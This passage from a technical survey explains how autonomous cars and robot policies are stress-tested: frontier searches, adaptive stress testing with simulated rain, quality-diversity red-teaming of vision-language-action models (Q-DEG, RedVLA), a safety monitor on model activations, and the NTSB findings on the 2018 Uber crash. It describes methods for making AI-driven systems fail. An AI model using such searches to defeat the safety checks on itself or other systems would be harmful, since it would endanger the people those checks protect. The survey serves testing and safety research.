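4. DeepJanus multiplies the two scores. A negative product means that the car managed one road and failed on the other, so the pair lies on the frontier.
5. It keeps pairs whose two roads are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found, then repeats the process for 100 generations.

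Rewarding differences between pairs spreads the search along the whole frontier. Without that reward, early trials got stuck in a small part of it. Pettersen and Zhu's first failure coefficient also locates a first failure, but only as the strength of a single filter varies.

Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained and a poorly trained version of the car. They did the same with a program that recognises handwritten digits, where DeepJanus bends the strokes. A road was valid if its tightest curve met the American design guideline for the car's speed, a radius of at least 47 feet (14 metres) at 15 mph. A digit was valid if a person could still read it correctly.

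| System | Failing inputs checked | Valid among them |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained on many kinds of road | 142 | 1 |
| Car trained on one wavy road | 229 | 56 |
| Digit classifier, 99.1% accurate | 90 | 69 |
| Digit classifier, 84.3% accurate | 90 | 82 |

The contrast is convincing for the cars. The well-trained car failed on only one road that meets the guideline, and that road meets it by just 11 centimetres. For each road it failed on, there is also a nearly identical road that the car handled. Most of these must also be tighter than the guideline allows, so the car can still drive some roads outside the range it was designed for.

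The digit results suggest that a good system can also fail on inputs that make sense to people. People could still read 77% of the images that the better classifier misclassified. They were less confident about these images, with an average of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the images that the weaker classifier misclassified. Only one person judged each image, so the line between valid and invalid is rather uncertain.

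The car's good result applies only to road shape. The simulated day was always clear, the road had fresh markings and no traffic, and the car drove slowly. The score is also lenient. It uses the car's centre of mass, so a run can pass with almost half the car over the line. The share of valid roads on the frontier depends on where the search went and on how different two pairs had to be for DeepJanus to keep both, so it isn't a failure rate.

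### When a failure is too artificial to count

A tester with enough freedom can make any system fail. Naziri and Stocco (2025) point out in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* that giving the other cars absurd speeds would be enough to cause a failure. Their tool, Foresee, starts from near misses in simulated drives and makes limited changes around them. For example, it swaps a car only for another car and makes sure that no two vehicles overlap at the start.

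Foresee's results are presented as realistic by design because every change stays within what the CARLA simulator allows. That is a weak guarantee, since the simulator can compute much that never happens on a road. For example, Foresee picks the nearest vehicle's steering command at random from the simulator's full range, which includes a hard swerve that few drivers would make.

A firmer criterion is whether the collision was physically avoidable. On dry asphalt, a car at 50 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop after the brakes take hold. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no braking system can prevent the collision, so the run can't be used to judge the software. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a test counts such a run as a failure. The tester should check that the collision was avoidable before blaming the system.

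Li and colleagues go further and exclude crashes that other road users cause by breaking the rules. Excluding these crashes would remove a large share of published findings. In a manual analysis they cite, other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents generated by the search tool AV-Fuzzer. Other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents generated by another method, which placed vehicles at random and gave them constant speeds.

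But the other driver being at fault is a poor reason to discard a test. People do run stop signs, and a driver who sees it coming is expected to brake. If the car had room to stop and didn't, the failure matters whoever was at fault. It makes more sense to drop the runs no driver could have survived and label the rest with how unusual the other driver's behaviour was.

A test can also be too easy for a pass to count. Take a merge where two cars travel at the same speed and can collide only within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances to that point differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if the car under test ignores the other one. Li and colleagues call such a pass a false acceptance. They accept only tests that the car would fail if it kept its speed.

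### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Testers usually concentrate on the hardest cases they consider fair and assume that a system that passes them will also pass the easier ones. Without that assumption, a handful of hard tests can't replace testing in thousands of easier situations.

Li and colleagues tested the assumption in situations that they could rank by difficulty with hardly any room for dispute. The car under test has to give way at an intersection, a merge or a lane change. Another vehicle approaches the conflict point at the speed limit, and a stationary vehicle stands some distance beyond it. The car can wait or go first. Going first is safe only if the car gets there before the other vehicle and can still stop behind the stationary one. The critical configuration has the shortest distances at which both are possible:

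distance of the approaching vehicle = T · v_limit

distance of the stationary vehicle = B(v_c)

T is the time the car needs to reach the conflict point while accelerating, v_c is the car's speed at that point, B gives the braking distance from that speed, and v_limit is the speed limit. If the car needs 2 seconds and the limit is 50 km/h, the approaching vehicle must be at least 28 metres away. If the car arrives at 36 km/h, it needs about 7 metres to stop on dry asphalt.

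Moving the approaching vehicle back to 40 metres and the stationary one to 15 keeps every previously safe manoeuvre safe and gives the car new ones. The study calls one case easier than another if its safe manoeuvres include all those of the harder case. An autopilot that gets through the critical configuration should therefore also get through the easier one.

Li and colleagues ran eight open autopilots in simulation. Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL consist of modules, while InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight passed some hard cases and then failed on safety in easier ones. Li and colleagues call these failures irrational, and they give them as a share of all test cases:

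| Situation | Irrational safety failures |
|---|---|
| Merge with a yield sign | InterFuser 1.7%, Transfuser 4.2%, LMDrive 4.9% |
| Lane change | InterFuser 3.8%, Apollo 3.9% |
| Intersection with traffic lights | MILE 7.3% |
| Intersection with yield signs | None |

All the AI autopilots appear in the table, with rates from 1.7% to 7.3%, but each in only one or two situations. Apollo is the only modular system that appears. The comparison makes the other three modular systems look somewhat better than they are, because an autopilot counts as inconsistent only if it passes a hard case but fails an easier one. Autoware never moved in the lane-change tests, so it could not be inconsistent there.

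These rates come from chosen test cases rather than real roads, and the eight systems are openly available software, so the figures don't apply to a commercial robotaxi. A tester would also want to repeat each passed hard case and each failed easy one, since behaviour that varies from run to run can produce the same pattern. Even a few repeatable cases would be enough to show that a system can fail an easier case and pass a harder one.

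Far more failures occurred where testers would expect them, near the distances at which the decision changes from waiting to going first. At intersections with yield signs, Transfuser failed in this way in 71.5% of test cases. The irrational failures are rarer but harder to find, because testers skip the easier cases once the system has passed the hard one.

Some autopilots also reacted to things that should make no difference. In one test, LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle behind that vehicle, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both. Waiting is safe, but the gap LMDrive had used the first time was still there. Li and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which autopilots passed a scene but failed it after the testers rotated it on the map.

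### The same position and speed, but a different result

A map of a boundary also assumes that the quantities on its axes determine the outcome. Li and colleagues checked this by stopping a successful run partway through and starting a new test from the position and speeds reached. One run with the Carla autopilot started 11 metres before the conflict point at 5 m/s and ended safely. A new run started 2.7 metres further on, at the 6.3 m/s the car had reached there, but this time the autopilot accelerated less and collided.

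Braking showed the same dependence on history in seven of the eight autopilots. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 m/s than when it had slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. For Autoware the difference was 22 metres. An ordinary delay before the brakes take full effect may explain part of this. A car at 27.5 m/s covers those distances in 0.8 to 0.95 seconds, so a delay of that length would produce about the same gap. Whatever the cause, a tester who records only speed and distance will mark the same combination as safe in one test and unsafe in another. Tools like Foresee, which cut a short scene out of a longer drive and restart it, have to rule out the restart as the cause of the failure.

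This weakens any claim to have mapped a boundary. Testers often locate one by repeatedly halving the interval between a pass and a failure. Suppose a car merges safely when the approaching vehicle is 60 metres away and crashes at 20. The tester tries 40 metres (pass), 30 (pass) and 25 (fail), and reports that the car is safe at about 30 metres or more. If the car also crashes at 50 metres, the tester will miss it. The same problem can arise with simulated weather. Testing only in heavy snow would have missed the dip in confidence that Pettersen and Zhu found in the lightest snow.

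This criticism applies less to frontier pairs, because each pair is direct evidence that behaviour changes between two particular inputs. But the pairs provide no evidence about the region between the frontier and the ordinary cases, which DeepJanus does not need to keep searching once it has found the pairs.

Li and colleagues want makers to design autopilots that behave consistently, so that passing a few hard tests is good evidence of passing many easier ones. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for an end-to-end network. Until someone does, testers have to sample the easy region too. If 4% of that region consists of failures, 20 randomly chosen tests will all pass 44% of the time. Testers need 74 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and those tests cover only one kind of merge from one starting position.

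## How do search methods find failures that random trials miss?

Random tests are enough when failures are common, but if only one scene in 10,000 causes a failure, a tester needs to run about 30,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A search method can often find one in far fewer runs because it uses the result of each run to choose the next scene.

### Scene, run, score, next scene

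In most search methods, a list of numbers, θ, describes a scene, such as how dense the fog is, how high the sun stands and when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A program runs the system in that scene and calculates a score, J(θ). An optimiser then uses the scores so far to choose the next θ. The optimiser needs no access to the system's internals, so the method works on an end-to-end network as well as on a chain of modules.

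Suppose the score is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. Random testing records a pass whether the car misses by 40 centimetres or four metres. An optimiser uses the difference and tries more scenes like the near miss.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* uses a simple optimiser to deform the objects that a robot arm has to handle. The optimiser starts with a random population of deformed shapes and runs the robot's policy on each one in a simulator. It keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates and makes slightly altered copies of them for the next round. Each success rate comes from a batch of runs with the object in different starting poses, so one unlucky grasp has little influence on the search.

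Guiding a search with a score only works if the score gets worse as a scene approaches a failure. If each run returns only "passed" or "failed", all passing scenes get the same score, and the search is no better than random until it hits its first failure. A badly chosen score can also lead the search away from failures. For example, distance to a pedestrian can be misleading, because a car that skids past at three metres may be closer to a crash than one that passes at one metre under full control.

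Detailed simulators are slow to run, so some methods add a surrogate, a faster model that predicts the score without running the simulator. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) combines a surrogate with Bayesian optimisation, which picks scenes where the predicted result is bad or the prediction is uncertain. The result of each simulator run is then used to correct the surrogate. According to the paper, a poor initial surrogate can slow this correction in very complex systems.

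Testers can also search in the wrong place if they begin with the hardest scenes. Li and colleagues found that a system that passes those may still fail easier ones. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the whole range when the hardest tasks expose no failures and testers don't know where else to look.

### Worst, likeliest or most varied

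Two searches of the same system can return different failures because they maximise different things. Imagine a car with three weaknesses:

| Condition | Speed at impact | Chance per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fog and oncoming headlights | 60 km/h | 1 in 10 million |
| Reflections on a wet road | 30 km/h | 1 in 200,000 |
| Low sun | 10 km/h | 1 in 5,000 |

Suppose a vision system fails in fog, in low sun and on a wet road, and that the fog failure is the worst and the low-sun failure the most likely. A search for the worst failure should return the fog, and a search for the most likely one should return the low sun. Neither is likely to return the wet road, but a search for varied failures should return all three.

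Corso and colleagues use the term "most-likely failure analysis" for the search for the most likely failure. A search for varied failures sorts scenes into cells by a measure of similarity and maximises the sum of each cell's highest failure score.

A search for the worst failure tends towards extreme scenes because its score doesn't reward realism, so the tester has to limit the range of scenes beforehand. Searching for the most likely failure solves this problem but requires a model of how probable each disturbance is, and a wrong model of the weather produces the wrong "most likely" failure. A search for variety needs a definition of "different", and it keeps only one failure from each group that the definition treats as the same.

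### Finding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 in tests of a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They searched for the most likely flight paths that ended in a mid-air collision.

Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, adapted the method to a car's perception. A run counts as a failure when the software's picture of the traffic is badly wrong, rather than when the car crashes. The system under test has three modules: one detects vehicles in lidar scans, one tracks them from scan to scan, and one predicts where they will go.

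The recordings are 20-second drives in clear weather from nuScenes. At each step, the search picks a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice in a rain simulation. The seed therefore determines which lidar points disappear, which shift, and where raindrops produce false ones. The rain simulator is LISA, which Delecki and colleagues modified to calculate how probable each draw is. The altered scan goes through the three modules, and the search receives a reward:

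- log p(a) for each step, where p(a) is the probability of the draw a
- 0 when the system fails, which ends the run
- −α, a large penalty, if the recording ends without a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable. In an example with invented probabilities, one failing sequence has steps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.0025 and give a reward of −6.0. Another has three steps of 0.1, which multiply to 0.001 and give a reward of −6.9. The search ranks the first sequence higher, even though one of its steps is very unlikely.

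This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to high rewards. Delecki and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of seed, plays sequences to the end, and returns more often to branches that have led to high rewards. It adds new branches gradually, because there are so many possible seeds that it would otherwise visit each branch only once.

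A small demonstration shows what the reward achieves. Delecki and colleagues selected one car that was turning left, and let each lidar point on it disappear with a probability of 0.1. If n of its m points disappear, the probability of that draw is:

p = 0.1ⁿ · 0.9ᵐ⁻ⁿ

Each additional missing point makes a draw nine times less likely, so the search looks for a failure with as few missing points as possible. It found one that required removing 15 points from the front of the car in a single scan. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the prediction module forecast that the car would drive off in the opposite direction. An adversarial attack called ISO, which removes the points that matter most for detection, took out 112 points over the whole sequence, and the detector missed the car entirely.

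The most probable failing sequence the search tried is not a typical one, though. If the car had 150 points, an average draw would remove about 15 from every scan, whereas the search removed 15 from one scan and none from the others. Real interference of this kind would seldom affect only one scan.

For the main experiment, Delecki and colleagues ran the search on 123 recordings with simulated rain over the whole scene. A failure meant that the tracker lost a vehicle or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or that all five of the most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle really went. Random search had the same number of attempts, at most 2,000 per recording. The table gives the share of recordings in which each method found a failure:

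| Rain and type of failure | Adaptive stress testing | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20–40 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5–15 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5–15 mm an hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The search clearly helps in heavy rain. In milder rain, its lead over random search shrinks to about 12 recordings out of 123, and part of that may come from its extra computing time. The search took 90 minutes per recording and random search took 60, so with equal time random search could have made 50% more attempts.

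Ranking the methods by number of failures alone would put the ISO attack first, although it was the least realistic. It found failures in 69.1% of recordings, more than either of the other two methods, but it removed a much larger share of the points on the affected vehicles. Delecki and colleagues consider such disturbances unlikely on a real road. The attack also found no prediction failures, because an undetected vehicle has no predicted path.

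In one failure, the car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulls away. A slight disturbance from simulated rain in the scans makes that vehicle seem to be turning right, into the car's lane. A planner that acted on this prediction might brake hard for no reason, but the tests can't show whether it would because they are open-loop and contain no planner.

Which failure the search ranks as most likely also depends on two simplifications. The reward treats each step's disturbance as independent of the previous one, although a real downpour lasts for minutes. Each additional step also lowers the total reward, so the method favours failures that happen early. In heavy rain, the search's failures came after an average of 7.5 observations of a vehicle, compared with 12.2 for random search.

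Researchers still use the method with little change. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. A learning program again picks the disturbances, and its reward favours probable failures.

### Finding many different failures

A search that has found one failure can easily spend the rest of its time on close variations of it. Quality-diversity search avoids this with an archive, a grid of cells in which similar scenes share a cell. A new scene is valuable if its cell is empty or if the system being tested performs worse on it than on the scenes already there.

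Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use this method on VLAs. Their program, Q-DEG, changes the scene in ten simulated pick-and-place tasks from LIBERO and leaves the instruction alone. One round works like this:

1. An optimiser called CMA-ES draws eight scenes from a bell-shaped distribution, which at first is centred on the task's default scene. Each scene consists of 25 numbers. Six set the camera's position and angle, three the position of the lamp, three the colour of the table and three the colour of its reflections. The other ten are the coordinates of the objects.
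2. A repair program restores scenes that no longer fit the instruction. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the two have ended up far apart, the program moves them together by the smallest possible amount. The larger the repair, the lower the scene's score.
3. The VLA attempts the task four times in each scene. The score is the share of failures, except that a scene with four failures gets zero.
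4. Q-DEG records the activations in the last layer before the VLA's movement output, at the start of each attempt. These are 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, compresses them to two.
5. Those two numbers place the scene in one of the archive's 100 × 100 cells.
6. The optimiser receives the scene's score minus a threshold for that cell, and shifts its distribution towards the scenes with the best results.

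The threshold t drives the search towards new cells. It starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the distance to any higher score s:

t ← 0.9·t + 0.1·max(s, t)

Suppose the first scene in a cell fails in three of four attempts. The optimiser receives 0.75, and the cell's threshold rises to 0.075. After ten scenes in that cell with the same failure rate, the threshold is 0.49, so the optimiser receives only 0.26 for the eleventh. It would receive 0.50, almost twice as much, for a scene in an empty cell that fails half the time. When no scene in a round gives a positive result, the search restarts from the hardest scene in one of the occupied cells.

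Sorting scenes by the model's activations has an advantage over sorting them by lamp position or table colour, because scenes that differ only in ways that don't affect the VLA share a cell. For example, moving a lamp by a metre may make no difference to the VLA. However, the two remaining numbers capture only about half of the variation in the activations. They also describe the start of an attempt, so a scene where the arm misses the bowl and one where it drops the bowl halfway can still share a cell.

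### What Q-DEG found and what it left out

Zhao and colleagues gave Q-DEG 3,200 attempts per VLA, enough for 800 scenes, and compared it with two simpler methods. One drew scenes at random close to the defaults, and the other used CMA-ES to maximise failures without rewarding variety. All three methods found hundreds of scenes in which the VLA sometimes failed and sometimes succeeded. Plain CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG for two of the VLAs, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For π0.5, the most robust of the three VLAs, Q-DEG found more scenes as well as more varied ones. Zhao and colleagues think the varied scenes led Q-DEG to unusual arrangements that a narrower search never reaches.

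They kept a fifth of the scenes for evaluation and fine-tuned each VLA on its own successful attempts in the others, using the shortest success from each scene. To limit forgetting, they added a tenth of the original training data. The table gives success rates for the default tasks and for Q-DEG's held-out scenes:

| VLA | Default, before | Q-DEG scenes, before | Default, after | Q-DEG scenes, after |
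|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% | 89.6% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% | 93.8% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 38.0% | 95.6% | 81.8% |

The selection of scenes largely guaranteed a fall like the one from 98.4% to 38.0%, because the evaluation included only scenes in which the VLA had succeeded once, twice or three times in four attempts. The result shows that there are many such scenes near tasks the VLA has almost mastered, but it doesn't measure how often the VLA fails in ordinary use.

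Rewarding variety in a search means accepting some easier scenes, so Q-DEG's scenes were not always the hardest. π0-FAST succeeded in 54.8% of attempts in them, compared with 29.2% in scenes drawn at random near the defaults and 27.9% in scenes from plain CMA-ES.

Four attempts are also too few to sort scenes reliably by difficulty. A VLA with a 96.8% success rate has about a 12% chance of failing at least once in four attempts, so some ordinary scenes will be classed as difficult. If the success rate is 20%, the VLA has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts, in which case Q-DEG gives a difficult but solvable scene a score of zero.

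The rule that excludes scenes with four failures makes sense for training, because such scenes supply no successful attempt to learn from. It also removes scenes that no robot could manage, such as those with a bowl out of reach. The rule is less helpful for a red team, because it discards scenes that a person would find easy but the VLA never manages, and a red team wants to know about those blind spots. To keep such scenes, the tester would have to show by other means that the task is feasible, for example by steering the arm by hand.

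After fine-tuning, π0.5 gained almost 44 points in the held-out scenes and lost under 3 on the default tasks. π0-FAST gained only 1.3 points and lost 7.2 on the same measures, although it improved by almost 20 points in the randomly drawn scenes. Zhao and colleagues write that Q-DEG causes less forgetting than the simpler methods. That holds for two of the three VLAs, but OpenVLA-OFT kept slightly less on the default tasks after training on Q-DEG's scenes (93.8%) than after training on random ones (94.8%).

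The versions trained with Q-DEG did best for every VLA when results were averaged over the default tasks and the held-out scenes from all three methods. For π0.5, the lead over plain CMA-ES was only 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues also report an improvement in a small trial with a real arm.

### Why sampling the whole range did badly

Zhao and colleagues also tried uniform random sampling, in which each of the 25 numbers could take any valid value with equal probability. In the same number of attempts (3,200), this produced an average of 0 usable scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

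Nearly every random trial produced a scene so unusual that the VLA failed all four attempts. The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. Suppose each of a scene's 25 numbers is harmless within the middle 90% of its range. The chance that all 25 fall in that range is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If the harmless range is only 80%, the chance drops to about 0.4%.

Sampling close to the defaults has the opposite weakness, at least for strong models, because most of the scenes are too ordinary to make the model fail. The scenes useful for training lie in between, where the VLA succeeds some of the time. The optimiser finds them by trial and error, while a tester who samples at random has to guess how far they are from the default scene, and in 25 dimensions that distance differs by direction.

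However, uniform sampling did poorly partly because the scoring counted four failures as zero. If they had counted as the worst result, it would have looked like the best method. Whether we can learn anything about the VLA from those scenes depends on how many of them a competent robot could have managed, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure.

### Hazards, edited photographs and bent objects

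Q-DEG counts failed tasks, whereas RedVLA, a method by Zhang and colleagues that places an ordinary object in the arm's path, counts unsafe actions. RedVLA also searches a much smaller space. It changes only the object's position on the horizontal plane, moving it in one-centimetre steps towards the point where the gripper closed or came closest.

Most of RedVLA's success comes from where it first places objects. Before any optimisation, objects placed near the arm's recorded path already triggered the intended violation in 38.7% to 57.0% of single runs, depending on the VLA. Random starting positions did clearly worse, while random orientations made little difference.

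The optimisation adds less than π0.5's violation rate of 95.5% suggests, because each round of the search gives an unreliable robot another chance to fail, and the search stops at the first violation. When Zhang and colleagues reran the finished scenes on π0.5, a single run triggered the violation 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the scenes before optimisation. Across all pairs of models, optimisation raised the single-run rate by about 10 percentage points. Testers should therefore rerun every failure before reporting it, and give the rate from those reruns.

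Zhang and colleagues also used the unsafe runs to train a monitor that takes π0's internal activations as input and is meant to stop the arm before it does harm. The monitor cut the share of searches that succeeded from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks from its training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It also lowered the success rate on harmless tasks, by about 4 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

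All these searches need a simulator or a robot for every run. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts failures from edited photographs instead. An image model changes one thing, such as the colour of the table, in images from the start of ordinary runs, and a second model discards bad edits. The method then measures how far the policy's activations for each edited image lie from those for ordinary images, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. It sets this threshold so that the share of alarms on ordinary images equals the policy's known failure rate. The predicted success rate under the new condition is one minus the share of alarms on the edited images.

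They checked the predictions against more than 500 runs on a real arm, with two policies and twelve conditions. The predicted success rates were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. That is a good result, since a success rate measured in about 20 runs can easily be off by 0.1 itself. Surprisingly, the predictions also showed that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table would make hardly any difference.

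An unfamiliar image is an imperfect sign of failure, but the distance evidently works well enough to rank conditions. It can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. The method as tested also did not search for failures, since Majumdar and colleagues chose the twelve conditions in advance. They suggest a version that would start from the conditions with the worst predictions and look for similar ones.

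In *Geometric Red-Teaming*, a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) suggests which points on an object's surface to pull, and an optimiser decides how far. The rest of the surface follows smoothly, so a plug still looks like a plug. In trials with a real arm, the deformed shapes lowered success from 90% to as little as 22.5%, and fine-tuning on a deformed shape raised it back to as much as 90%. Some of the policies for inserting plugs and opening drawers receive the object's position directly, without a camera, so some of the failures this search finds come from weaknesses in contact and movement rather than vision.

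### Letting a language model write the tests

A language model can propose a whole traffic situation, including other vehicles and their behaviour, whereas an optimiser can only adjust the parameters that somebody has listed. CREAD, a testing program by Gu and colleagues, uses the language model GLM-5-Turbo to turn a starting scene into a harder one and choose a condition such as fog or night. A second agent applies the metamorphic test, comparing runs with and without degraded perception. A coordinator then chooses the next starting scene based on the results so far, including how severe and novel the failures were.

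To find out whether coordination helps, Gu and colleagues switched it off and then also removed the comparing agent. The table gives the number of failures per 100 scenes:

| Set-up | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents with coordination | 52 | 52 |
| Both agents without coordination | 14 | 58 |
| Test-writing agent alone | 12 | 38 |

Coordination almost quadrupled the number of failures on the highway but made no clear difference at the roundabout. Each set-up ran for only 50 rounds, and if each round was one scene, the roundabout result is 26 failures against 29. One possible reason is that a busy roundabout produces failures almost wherever the tester looks, which leaves less for a coordinator to improve.

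Coordination found more failures on the highway, but not more kinds of failure. Gu and colleagues distinguish five kinds, including collisions, near misses and leaving the lane, and the set-ups with and without coordination both found 3.9 of them on average. The additional failures may be variations on scenes that had already caused failures, which is the problem Q-DEG's archive is meant to solve. CREAD's coordinator keeps a rough archive of its own, but five categories are too coarse to show whether that archive helps.

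The experiment also can't show what the language model contributes, because all three set-ups use it. To find out, Gu and colleagues would have to replace it with a program that alters the starting scenes at random. The simulated car followed a fixed set of rules, with noise in place of real perception, so the 52 failures measure how well CREAD searches, not how well any real car drives in fog.

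## How can components that each work correctly fail together?

A search like Q-DEG tests the system as a whole. It finds a scene in which the system fails, but it doesn't show which component caused the failure, and sometimes no single component did.

Suppose a cup-handling robot has camera software that locates a cup to within 10 millimetres, an arm that reaches any requested point to within 5 millimetres, and a gripper that, when open, leaves 12 millimetres of room on each side of the cup. Usually the errors are small or partly cancel out. But if the camera is off by 9 millimetres and the arm by 4 in the same direction, the gripper arrives 13 millimetres off and knocks the cup over. Both components met their specifications, so each would still pass its own tests.

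### A strict and a loose definition

In the strict sense, an interaction failure is a system failure in which every component meets its own specification, as in the cup example. In the loose sense, it is a failure caused by two or more errors together, each of which the system would have tolerated alone. If the camera is off by 11 millimetres and the arm by 2, the gripper also misses by 13, but this is an interaction failure only in the loose sense because the camera is outside its specification. A motor that burns out and drops the cup fits neither definition, because that one fault is enough to cause the failure.

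Better component tests would have caught the camera that was off by 11 millimetres, but testing against the existing specifications would not have caught the first case. Outsiders can seldom prove that a real accident was a strict interaction failure because companies rarely publish their components' specifications.

### How such failures arise

Two controllers can issue conflicting commands. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes this problem in a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Volvo's automatic emergency braking and Uber's software could both send commands to the brakes, but Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command over the other. The two systems' radars also used the same frequencies and could misread each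 other's signals. With both systems running, the car could have failed even if each system worked correctly on its own. The companies avoided this by having Volvo's system switch off whenever Uber's was driving.

An error can also grow as it passes downstream. For example, a detector may give positions to within 20 centimetres, as specified, while the next module calculates speed from two positions a tenth of a second apart. If the two positions are off by 20 centimetres in opposite directions, a pedestrian standing still appears to run at 4 metres per second. If the car swerves as a result, this is a strict interaction failure. The Tesla crash that Yurtsever and colleagues describe meets neither definition on their account, because the misclassified trailer was apparently enough to make the rest of the chain fail.

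Late data can cause a strict failure too. Suppose detection, tracking and planning run in sequence, and each takes the tenth of a second it is allowed. Every module is on time, but the sensor data is three tenths of a second old when the plan is ready. If the planner treats the object list as current, a car moving at 50 km/h will be about 4 metres further along than the plan assumes.

A monitor or fallback can be designed around a wrong assumption. Many engineers would program a robot arm to back away when it bumps into something, assuming the obstacle is in front. If somebody's hand is behind the elbow, the arm crushes it while backing away. The contact sensor and the retreat both work as specified, so this is also a strict failure.

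Redundancy fails when one cause disables both the main system and its backup. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks together. A robotaxi could cope with either loss alone, but if it needs remote help at a dark signal, it may have no connection to ask for it. If signals and network each failed independently for one hour in 10,000, both would be down at once for about one hour in 11,000 years. If the same power cuts caused all the failures, both would be down for almost an hour every year.

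Finally, many copies of a system can strain a resource they share. For example, a hundred warehouse robots might each correctly drive to a charger when their battery falls to 20%. If they all start the morning fully charged, they arrive at the ten chargers at about the same time, and some run out of power while waiting. A test with one robot would not show this strict failure.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

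On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car driven by Uber's system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point. The system first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. The data that NTSB investigators recovered show what happened next:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
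|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and other, several changes | Stationary or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
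| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The wrong labels need not have been fatal. The software predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. So although the sensors kept detecting the woman as she crossed, the software never predicted that she would keep crossing. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

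The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, and the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within those limits. In such cases, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

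When the pause ended, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. In that case, it was designed to sound a warning and slow gently, not to brake fully to soften the impact. The operator touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB names her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped if it had been on. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above 69 km/h, the NTSB's listed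 maximum for the system's pedestrian function.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of which design rule mattered most. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had skipped the pause and braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed, it would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h, because the braking would have taken too long to build up. Without the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h. But at 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within all of Uber's limits. If the software had kept her earlier positions and predicted by then that she would cross, the pause would not have mattered.

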